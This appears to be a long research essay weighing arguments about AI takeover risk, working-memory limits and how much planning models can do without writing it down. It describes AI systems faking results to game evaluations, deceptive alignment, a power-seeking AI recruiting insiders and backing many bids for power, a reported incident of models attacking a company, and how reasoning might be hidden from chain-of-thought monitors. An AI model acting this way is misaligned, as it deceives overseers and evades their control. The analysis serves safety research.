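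The figures are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. The copies can earn money from ordinary jobs and spend it on processors to run more copies. They can also do research that makes each copy cheaper to run. None of them ever has to understand anything that a person could not. If they come to share a goal that conflicts with human interests, people face something like a hostile country whose highly educated population can grow as fast as it can obtain hardware.

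Copies could also share knowledge in ways that people cannot. Forecasters whom the Good Judgment Project put into teams did better than individuals with comparable training, by 0.05 to 0.10 on the Brier score in the first year. Sotala suspects that the gain would have been larger if team members had not had to read much of the same material and could have shared what they knew faster than by writing and reading. An AI could also learn from a vast number of chess or Go games in parallel, whereas a person can study only one at a time.

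The copies could also hire help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers the observation that the world's most powerful people are rarely its cleverest by pointing out that powerful people hire clever ones, and that an AI could hire both people and other AIs.

A large workforce is less of an advantage, however, when all its members are the same. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are copies that go wrong for the same reason, it is still 20 per cent. More copies then add labour but little judgement, and a trick that fools one may fool them all. An operator could reduce this problem by training the copies on different material or giving them different roles, but that may also make them harder to hold to a single goal.

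People combine their minds too, as Barak and Edelman stress, and unlike copies, they differ from one another. More importantly, a workforce of copies runs in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. At first, people could turn it off, provided that they noticed the danger in time and agreed on what to do. The argument from numbers therefore depends on a great deal of hardware that somebody else controls, even though it doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

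### Danger without long plans

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI could take control only if it were much better than humans at long-range strategy. Their critics describe two ways that training on short tasks could produce an AI that works against people over long periods, even if it plans no better than humans do.

A firm that wants an AI to write the software that runs its business could judge the work by having an expert approve each design decision, or by running the software and seeing whether customers are satisfied. Judging by results usually works better, especially once the AI knows more about programming than the expert. But it also rewards the AI for making results look good, for example by editing the error logs or faking customer reports.

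Suppose the firm discovers the cheating a month later, by talking to customers directly, and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to cheat only in ways that nobody will discover within a month, which requires it to care about what happens after the task is finished. Each time the firm checks over a longer period, its training favours systems whose cheating escapes the longer check, and so selects for long-term goals that the firm never wanted. Eventually the only failures left are those that people never get the chance to correct.

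In the second mechanism, which researchers call deceptive alignment, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. If it understands that its developers will change it if it performs poorly, it has a reason to perform well until training ends, because a changed system would no longer pursue the goal. Almost any long-term goal gives it this reason. Good behaviour in training therefore does little to distinguish an AI that wants to do the task from one that is waiting for an opportunity to pursue its own goal.

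Both mechanisms concern an AI's goals, so limits on planning do not rule them out. But the AI still has to be good enough at tampering or pretending to get past people who are looking for either, so a limit on those skills would offer some protection.

Sceptics reply that firms have good reasons to look for deception. A firm whose AI fakes its sales figures loses money, just as it would with a dishonest accountant, and companies spend heavily to prevent fraud. Most of the cost of pollution, by contrast, falls on outsiders. Sceptics add that deception would have to arise very consistently, because if only some AI systems deceived their developers, people could use the others to help catch them, and the failures would serve as a warning. The critics expect firms that notice cheating to choose the cheapest remedy, which is to train the AI until the cheating is no longer visible. That may or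 may not remove the cause, and society as a whole would bear most of the risk.

Relying on short-term AI for defence is also difficult because people have to tell it what to do, and "keep intruders out" is much harder to define than "win this game". Training an AI to find software flaws is fairly easy, because security experts already catalogue and score them, and anyone can check a claimed break-in by repeating it. But it is much harder to know that no flaws remain, and harder still for the defences of a laboratory or a city than for a program.

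### Modest persuasion in the right places

A power-seeking AI might need to be only a little more persuasive than a charismatic person if it concentrated on a few people who could help it. It might not need the extreme superpersuasion that sceptics doubt most.

Such an AI could recruit capable people without being a mastermind. Some people already become strongly attached to chatbots. A likeable AI might win the trust of an engineer, a security specialist and someone who knows a politician, who would not otherwise have worked together. Half a dozen people with different skills can achieve a lot if they trust one another, and the AI could make that trust possible by acting as their go-between. It could also find someone to act as its public face in return for wealth or status. If it had money, it would have to rely even less on persuasion.

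The people who run AI companies would be especially valuable allies for an AI. They tend to believe that AI will turn out well and may be proud of the systems they have built, so an AI would not have to change their minds much. Their products also write software for other companies and talk to huge numbers of people. An AI that controlled one such company could gain access to much of the world's code.

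An AI could also improve its odds by supporting many ambitious people at once, dropping those who failed and waiting for a crisis. Historical dictators needed luck as well as skill, and Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity. But if an AI backed 200 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87 per cent.

It is doubtful that one AI's attempts to manipulate people would be independent, because they would resemble one another and the discovery of one would put people on guard against the rest. A hacker can take over a computer in a moment, but people notice when someone is gathering power in a society, and rivals have strong reasons to stop them. Evolution may also have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in mathematics, since winning others over helped our ancestors survive and reproduce,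 while proving theorems did not. And the people who grow most attached to chatbots may not be the engineers and officials who would be most useful to an AI.

An AI that helped an ally into power would still depend on that person, and on everyone who took orders from them, if it could not build and run machines without human labour. It could urge them to build robots that would end its dependence, but they might refuse or turn it off. The German conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to control him and failed, although they had far more than charm and money to work with.

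## Does bounded memory cap the depth of an AI's insights?

The universality argument depends on the assumption that paper or a computer can make up for a person's limited working memory. If they cannot fully, some ideas may be out of reach for any mind with a small working memory, human or artificial. Such a limit could reduce the risk from AI by keeping it from inventing weapons or strategies that depend on very complicated ideas. But if an AI had a larger working memory than people, the same limit would apply only to people, and the AI might have ideas that nobody could follow.

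### The working-memory hypothesis

In a draft post on how research fields advance, *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold suggests that people make new concepts by combining existing ones, and that they can do this only if they can hold all the parts in mind at once. He puts ordinary capacity at four to seven chunks, where a chunk is a group of items learned so well that it takes up one place in working memory. Writing things down might raise the number to ten, though he admits he made that figure up. An idea with 30 parts would then be too much for even the cleverest person in the field.

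Compression gets around this limit. A new concept made of five parts takes up five places in memory at first, but with practice it takes up only one, which leaves room to combine it with others. Arnold thinks this is why good explanations matter so much, and why it helped that specialists at Bell Labs could walk down the hall and question an inventor. A reply to his post adds that a compressed concept is of little use until it is connected to other ideas. The definition of a prime number is easy to remember, but nobody would think of using primes to make a digital signature until they knew how hard it is to factor the product of two large ones.

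A mind that can hold *k* chunks in working memory can form a concept only by combining at most *k* chunks that it already has. This limits each step of learning, but not how far a series of steps can go. If *k* is six, a chunk may contain six smaller chunks, each of which contains six more. Two levels then hold 36 parts, and four levels hold 1,296. So a small working memory rules out an idea with many parts only if nobody can sort those parts into useful groups.

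### How much people can hold and combine

The figure of seven comes from the psychologist George Miller, who observed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) that people can repeat back a list of about seven items, and that an item can be a word or a single letter. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that the number is closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

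With practice, people learn to remember several things as a single item. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared, because there were no familiar groups to recognize. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported a more extreme case in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). After more than 200 hours of practice, a student could repeat back 79 digits, up from seven, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so he had become better at grouping digits without enlarging his short-term memory.

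People can repeat a list without combining its items. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested combination more directly in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), using graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. People had to consider all the variables together to interpret a graph, so breaking the problem into parts helped little. They became slower and less accurate as the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. This supports the core of Arnold's hypothesis, though the participants, unlike someone who has worked in a field for years, had no time to develop chunks for the problems.

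One anecdote also suggests that notes can help. A person whose stroke had damaged their working memory could still handle simple problems, but lost track as soon as a problem had a second level of indirection. About two weeks into their recovery, they reinvented the idea of making a list and suddenly felt much cleverer.

### Thirty parts in six chunks

Thirty parts form 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). If someone sorts the parts into six chunks of five, 60 pairs lie within chunks (ten in each) and the other 375 connect parts in different chunks. A person who thinks only about the chunks sees 15 pairs of chunks, each standing for 25 pairs of parts.

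Chunking works when those 375 interactions hardly matter. A car's engine has hundreds of parts, but it affects the gearbox almost entirely through one turning shaft, so an engineer designing the gearbox can treat the engine as a single thing that supplies a certain force at a certain speed. But suppose a patient takes 30 drugs, five for each of six conditions. Grouping the drugs by condition hides the interactions the doctor most needs to see, such as a heart drug that can react badly with an antifungal.

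But she does not need a larger working memory to find them. If she can consider six drugs at a time and write down what she learns, she can cover every pair in 31 sittings. Six sittings cover the original groups. In each of the other 25, she considers one drug from every group, chosen so that each of the 375 remaining pairs comes up exactly once.

Notes help less when an effect depends on more parts at once. There are 4,060 ways to choose three drugs from 30, and only 60 of those trios lie within a group. A sitting with six drugs covers 20 trios, so checking them all would take at least 203 sittings. If a reaction occurs only when the patient takes seven particular drugs together, looking at six at a time will not reveal it.

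Yet even an interaction among all 30 parts may require very little memory from someone who knows the rule. For example, if a lamp lights when an odd number of 30 switches are up, someone who knows this can work out whether it is lit by walking along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. But someone who doesn't know the rule and watches only six of the switches, or even 29, as people flip them at random will find no connection with the lamp. They could discover the rule by recording all 30 switches and the lamp on a few dozen occasions and solving the resulting equations on paper, but they would first have to suspect a rule of that kind. Carrying out a calculation can therefore take much less working memory than having the idea behind it.

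### What the memory theorems prove

Theorems about small memories apply to carrying out calculations. Schuurmans (2023) begins *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by noting that a language model that always gives the same output for the same input, and reads only a bounded amount of text, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine cannot perform some simple tasks for inputs of every length, such as checking that every opening bracket has a matching closing one.

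Schuurmans then connects the model to an external memory. At each step, a simple program passes a prompt from the memory to the model, and the model's answer determines what the program stores and which prompt it fetches next. Schuurmans wrote a set of prompts that makes this loop imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, which makes 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 distinct cases. He tried each case on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and it answered correctly every time. Because any longer calculation is a sequence of these cases, the system can run any program without further training.

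The proof assumes unlimited external memory and no errors. Schuurmans made the model deterministic by always taking its most probable output, but he still describes its behaviour as brittle. Some models he tried failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the need for outside programs to manage the memory weakens the result, and that language models can be universal without added memory, although adding it has practical benefits. The method is also very inefficient, since each small step takes a full call to a very large model. Schuurmans also wrote the program himself, so he showed that a model with external memory can carry out any program, but left open whether it could have devised the program.

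For 50 years, the best general result was that a calculation taking *t* steps on a Turing machine with several tapes needs at most about *t* / log *t* units of memory. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that about √(*t* log *t*) units are enough. For a calculation of a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the limit from about 25 billion units to about six million.

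His method divides the calculation into blocks. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, which depend on still earlier ones, so the calculation forms a tree with the final result at its root. Williams works through the tree with an algorithm by Cook and Mertz. It reuses the same memory at each level, rather than storing results at every level as the obvious approach would, and recomputes earlier results whenever it needs them.

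The procedure is extremely slow. One part of it takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of a block, and in the trillion-step example a block is about six million steps long. The number of steps for that part would have nearly two million digits, again ignoring constant factors. Williams leaves open whether any method can save memory without adding so much time. He also does not know how to extend the theorem to machines that can jump to any place in memory, as ordinary computers do, unless the pattern of jumps is easy to work out in advance. Like Schuurmans, he assumes machines that never make mistakes.

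Memory still matters in theory. Williams relies on an older theorem that a machine with substantially more memory can solve problems that a machine with less cannot, however long it runs. But an AI that can rent terabytes of storage will probably run out of time or make a serious mistake before it reaches that limit.

### How much language models hold in mind

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to observe directly what Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, represent internally. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then checked which patterns were active while the model read or wrote other text. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while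 copying a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "orange" and "lemon" were active, although the model wrote neither word.

They compare these active concepts with a global workspace, an idea from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a few items at a time available to many processes at once. With the workspace suppressed, the model could still classify text and write fluently, but its accuracy on questions that needed several steps of reasoning fell close to zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems suffered much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, apparently because writing served part of the workspace's function.

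Gurnee and colleagues report that the model had a limited capacity, with about 25 patterns typically active at once. These accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Because several patterns may represent one idea, the researchers also gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read were active at any point, with only one or two in any single layer, and the total did not grow as the list went on. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were active once the model had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. It seems to have been representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate animals. If the list then switched to colours, the animals stopped being active within a few words.

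Six words in Claude and six chunks in a person are different measurements, although the result resembles human chunking. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the exact count depends on the researchers' cut-off. Claude can also look up a word that has dropped out of the workspace, because it is still in the context window, whereas a person cannot look back at a list they have only heard. A more relevant result for Arnold's hypothesis is that the model could think about two concepts at once but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while keeping an unrelated concept active. That suggests a limit on using pieces of information together, although it does not show how the limit would change in a larger model or one trained differently.

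Tests on long documents also separate holding information from combining it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, three kinds of task. The first was to find a single phrase in irrelevant text, so the amount of relevant information stayed the same as the text grew. The second, OOLONG, required the model to classify almost every entry in a list and combine the results, so the work grew in proportion to the length. In the third, OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depended on almost every pair of entries, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the work.

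GPT-5 kept finding single phrases as the text grew, but its accuracy fell on OOLONG and fell even sooner on OOLONG-Pairs. It scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens, and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of what its context window can hold. A larger window would not have helped, because the whole text already fitted.

### Working around the window

Zhang and colleagues improved these scores by keeping the text out of the model's window. In their recursive language model, a programming environment stores the text, and the model receives only brief information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models, whose answers it stores. With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the pieces, the score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 58, and the average cost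 rose from 16 to 33 cents a task. When the researchers let these smaller models call other models, the score reached 76. A more common workaround is to have the model summarise its text whenever the window fills. This works only if some of the details can safely be lost, and it still scored 0.1.

The approach also handles far more text than fits in the context window. On questions about document collections of six to eleven million tokens, the recursive system scored 91.3. OpenCode, an existing coding tool, scored 94 when it kept the documents in a file.

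GPT-5 probably scored 76 because it no longer had to see thousands of interactions at once, not because it had learned to. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues describe, the helpers classified entries line by line. Once each entry has a label, ordinary code can compare the labels of every pair. The interactions were numerous but simple, so one label could capture everything relevant about an entry.

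They tested the recursive system on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts, where a good division is harder to find. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-5.2, by the recursive system built on it, and by that system with hints from the researchers on how to divide up the problem.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with hints |
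|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive system did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone until people gave it hints about how to divide the problem. It could store intermediate results and call for help with or without the hints, so its worse results without them came from dividing the problem poorly. Even with hints, it failed about two-thirds of the mathematics problems.

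Dividing a problem also hides information. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a recursive model that keeps a stack of frames and whose running copy can read only the top one. That copy solves its part of the problem there and returns only the answer. If there is an important connection between information in two frames, neither copy may be able to notice it.

Deeper recursion does not always help either. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), one researcher's attempt to reproduce the experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion severely damaged performance. The models made unnecessary calls, used huge numbers of tokens and stopped giving answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-Coder did worse with extra levels on three of four tasks, because its frequent coding errors spread to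 the helpers.

Some of this limit reflects models' current skill, which training can improve. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent.

Errors accumulate in long tasks even when it is obvious how to divide them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models had managed five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero. A model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong will typically fail after about a hundred moves.

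Their system makes a fresh call to a model for each move and shows it only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and discards any answer with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

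With *p* at 99 per cent and a lead of three votes, the system chooses a wrong move about once in a million, so it has roughly a one in three chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of more than a million steps with no errors, and found that relatively small models were good enough.

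The formula assumes that the votes are independent, but copies of one model may make the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues also took the steps as given, and they describe automatically finding the best division into steps as an open question. The puzzle is extremely long, but each move depends only on the current arrangement of the disks and a simple rule, so solving it never requires an idea with many interacting parts.

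### What notes may not repair

Files can hold more than any context window, and error correction can keep a system on course for a million steps. Limited memory is therefore a weak reason to expect an AI to fail at a long project, since engineers already know how to loosen that limit.

Notes help less when success depends on noticing how a problem's many parts interact and nobody knows which parts belong together. Thirty parts can be sorted into six groups of five in about 120 million billion ways. Even a very fast system could not examine them all carefully, so it needs some sense of which groupings are promising. People acquire that sense through practice. Sotala describes novices who reason carefully through their options but often do badly because they do not know what is relevant.

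An AI can acquire useful groupings through training, as the animal lists suggest. Its developer can then copy the trained model, whereas each person has to learn such groupings for themselves. So even an AI with no more working memory than a person might build up layers of concepts much faster than a human research field does. Developers might also enlarge the memory itself, perhaps in a form that people cannot read.

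So far, no result shows a lasting limit on how many interacting parts an AI can consider at once. The human experiments concern brains, which nobody can redesign, and the theorems concern calculations whose rules someone already knows. The six active words were measured in particular models, and GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 0.1 to 76 without any change to the model itself. But these successes do not show that the limit has gone, because the systems did best on tasks they could divide into fairly simple pieces.

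A better test would adapt Halford's design for language models. Researchers could keep the amount of text fixed, increase the number of interacting variables, and choose problems that can't be simplified by grouping variables. Running the test on successive models, with and without notes, would show whether the number of variables they can handle is rising. If that number stopped rising near the human figure of four, AI might never have certain ideas that are also beyond people. It could still have the kinds of ideas that people have had, including designs for nuclear weapons.

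## How many steps ahead can a model plan without writing them down?

Some problems involve only a few pieces of information but take many steps, each depending on the one before. If a harmful plan takes more steps than a language model can work out without writing them down, the model can still make the plan, but part of it has to appear in its chain of thought, where a monitor could find it.

### Why long reasoning has to be written

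Suppose a model has to follow a trail through numbered boxes, where each box contains the number of the next. One layer of a transformer might find the second box, and a later layer could use that result to find the third. The search has to stop at the last layer, because only a written token can carry a result from there back to the first layer. If the model writes the number of the box it has reached, the next forward pass can continue from that box, but if it writes "the", the next pass can't use the last layer's result.

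A longer prompt hardly changes this, because the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. The extra tokens let it do more calculations at once, but not many more in sequence.

Latent planning is planning that a model does inside a forward pass, without writing any steps down. The safety margin is the gap between the longest plan a model can make this way and the shortest plan that would do serious harm. Models' need to write steps down has already helped investigators. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

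The margin also depends on whether the model's text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide its reasoning undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do without writing anything down, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat a network as a circuit of simple operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, and so does applying a simple function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that run in parallel do not add to it.

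Many circuits can compute the same function, so they define the depth of a network as that of the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*.

The measure considers only circuits of reasonable size, meaning no larger than some polynomial in the number of the network's parameters (the values that training adjusts). Without this limit, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would make almost any calculation look shallow. Opaque serial depth applies the same measure only to the computation between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next.

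A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output illustrates the count. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
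| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. The second adds four numbers in two rounds, first in pairs and then the two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take only ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable. They found a depth of at most 4,490 for the model with one billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its maximum depth is only about 2.6 times as great. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

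These figures are upper bounds and don't measure what the models can do. Someone might find a shallower circuit for the same network. More importantly, 11,662 operations don't amount to 11,662 steps of a plan, because a single step of reasoning may take many additions and multiplications. A model may also never learn to use all the depth it has.

Sheffield and colleagues give an example of depth that is useless for planning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, each of the 61 layers twice runs a long series of adjustments on just 16 numbers. These adjustments account for 12,200 operations, but they use nothing the model has learned, so they could hardly be used for dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the measure of depth, but still think the measure is useful because anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training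 begins.

They found no depth above 17,000 in any open model that reasons in text. Among these models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so a model needs 16 times as many parameters to become twice as deep. If developers keep the same designs and increase training computation fivefold each year, depth should double only every three to four years.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone, or checking whether training rewarded the model for writing as people do. Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the second method, counting a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating human material and nobody has since deliberately given it a different kind of meaning. Under this rule, a chain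 of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that a model has to write down long reasoning, but people may not be able to understand what it writes.

### Designs that would loosen the limit

The transformer's limit comes from its architecture, so a developer can remove it. The table compares four designs using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formulas, where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *R* the number of reasoning steps, and *D* the number of values that represent each token. The last column gives rough counts of passes through a layer or from one token to the next, for a model with 50 layers and 1,000 tokens or reasoning steps, ignoring the logarithms.

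| Design | What it can pass on without writing | Depth grows in proportion to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Results from lower layers to higher ones | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 50 |
| Recurrent network | Also a hidden state from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1,050 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The last layer's output, back to the first layer | *L* × *R* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 50,000 |
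| Black-box memory | Stored internal states, from one session to another | No bound from *L*, *T* and *D* | Unbounded |

In a recurrent network with 50 layers processing 1,000 tokens, a calculation can move up a layer or across to the next token, so it can make at most about 1,050 moves in sequence. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last layer's output back into the first layer instead of turning it into a word. Each of 1,000 reasoning steps then passes through all 50 layers, which raises the limit to about 50,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read these internal states, though they acknowledge that researchers may find a way.

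With black-box memory, a model could save an internal state on Monday, develop it further on Tuesday and save it again, so its opaque serial depth could keep growing without limit. A model that keeps its memories as text can work on very long projects without increasing that depth, because people can read what it passes on in each note.

Some recurrent designs do not reach the bound in the table. Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, usually passes a hidden state from token to token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation can do most of the computation in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

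A looped transformer is a smaller departure from the ordinary design. It runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so repeating the whole network three times would triple its depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026. He cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so developers have a strong reason to adopt the design. OpenAI's researchers say the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

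Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, but does not suppress the chain of thought. A model that does more at each token may need to write less, and moving to a larger model has the same effect. Because OpenAI says Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the company's previous models. That increase would be far less than continuous latent reasoning allows, but it would still equal several years of growth at the usual rate. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning was less dependable for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might loop their models many more times.

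### The star-graph experiments

Opaque serial depth limits what a network could do, but researchers need experiments to find out how much of that depth a model uses. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a puzzle on a star graph, in which several branches of equal length spread out from a centre. The model sees the connections in random order, along with the centre and a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first point after the centre on that branch.

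Suppose the centre is 7, the target is 8, and the connections are 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 5–1, 2–9, 7–5, 3–6, 7–2 and 6–10. Three branches leave the centre, through 2, 3 and 5, and nothing about these points shows which one leads to the target. The easiest method is to work backwards. The target connects to 1, 1 connects to 5, and 5 connects to the centre, so the answer is 5. This puzzle takes three steps, and longer branches take more. The numbers on the points are random, so a model cannot succeed by remembering old puzzles.

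Xu and colleagues trained most of their models only on final answers. They also trained each model on puzzles of a single length, so it could not learn the method on short branches and extend it to longer ones. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

They converted accuracy into a skill score that allows for guessing. With *k* branches,

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

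so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. A model passed at a given length if its result with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches was so good that guessing would produce it no more than once in 100,000 tests. This is a low bar. On 100 puzzles with ten branches, a guesser gets about ten right, and a model needed only 26 to pass.

| Model | Training puzzles per setting | Most steps passed |
|---|---|---|
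| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 7 |

OpenAI does not let outsiders train GPT-5.4 further, so Xu and colleagues tested it differently. They turned off its written reasoning and put three solved puzzles in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. It did better than chance at seven steps but not at eight. Without the solved puzzles, it reached only five steps.

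Increasing model size helped much more with extra branches than with longer ones. The small transformer could not solve puzzles with ten branches even at three steps. Qwen2.5-7B solved those puzzles perfectly but failed at four steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that making models bigger does little to help them plan further ahead without writing out the steps.

The larger models had far fewer training puzzles, which weakens the comparison. GPT-4o had 100, a thousandth as many as the small transformer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might raise the limit. They doubt that data alone would be enough, because performance usually dropped from nearly perfect to chance when they added a single step, and more data did not remove the limit in the open models.

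### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

The models could solve longer puzzles than they could learn from. After training on five-step puzzles, the best models did better than chance on puzzles of up to eight steps. But when Xu and colleagues trained models directly on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles, the models never did better than chance. A model has to discover how to step backwards during training, but once it has, it can often repeat the step a few more times.

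Training on final answers makes this difficult because a partly correct method scores almost no better than guessing. A model that works back two steps from the target of a five-step puzzle still has to guess which branch to choose. In the experiments, the small transformer first learned to name one of the points next to the centre. It then either improved suddenly to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training puzzles. Barak and Edelman expect the same difficulty in training for long-term goals.

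The detailed scores also suggest that success depended partly on luck. On five-step puzzles, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five and ten branches but did no better than guessing with four. Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches and failed with two, three and ten. Four branches are unlikely to be too many for a model that can handle ten, so the models probably happened to learn the method in some training runs but not in others.

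Xu and colleagues enlarged the small transformer from eight layers to 16 and then 32, but it still failed at four steps. A further test showed that the eight-layer version had enough depth to plan more steps than it learned to in the main experiment. The researchers first trained it to write out every step backwards from the target, then gradually removed the written steps so that it had to do them internally. With two branches, it could then solve six-step puzzles without writing out the steps, although it failed at seven. With three or more branches, it still managed only three steps.

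Writing made the task easy for the larger models. When they were shown during training how to write out the backward path, the Qwen models learned the method in only about 20 training updates and solved 20-step puzzles, the longest that Xu and colleagues tried. The small transformer also solved most of the 20-step puzzles but failed when there were ten branches.

The strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling comes from an earlier experiment by Saparov and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss. In it, small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard search problems, so that they could learn a method on the easy ones and extend it. They then planned at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass, with almost perfect accuracy. The ceiling in the star-graph experiments is therefore a limit on what a model discovers without help, and does not show how many steps a transformer can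 carry out once it knows the method.

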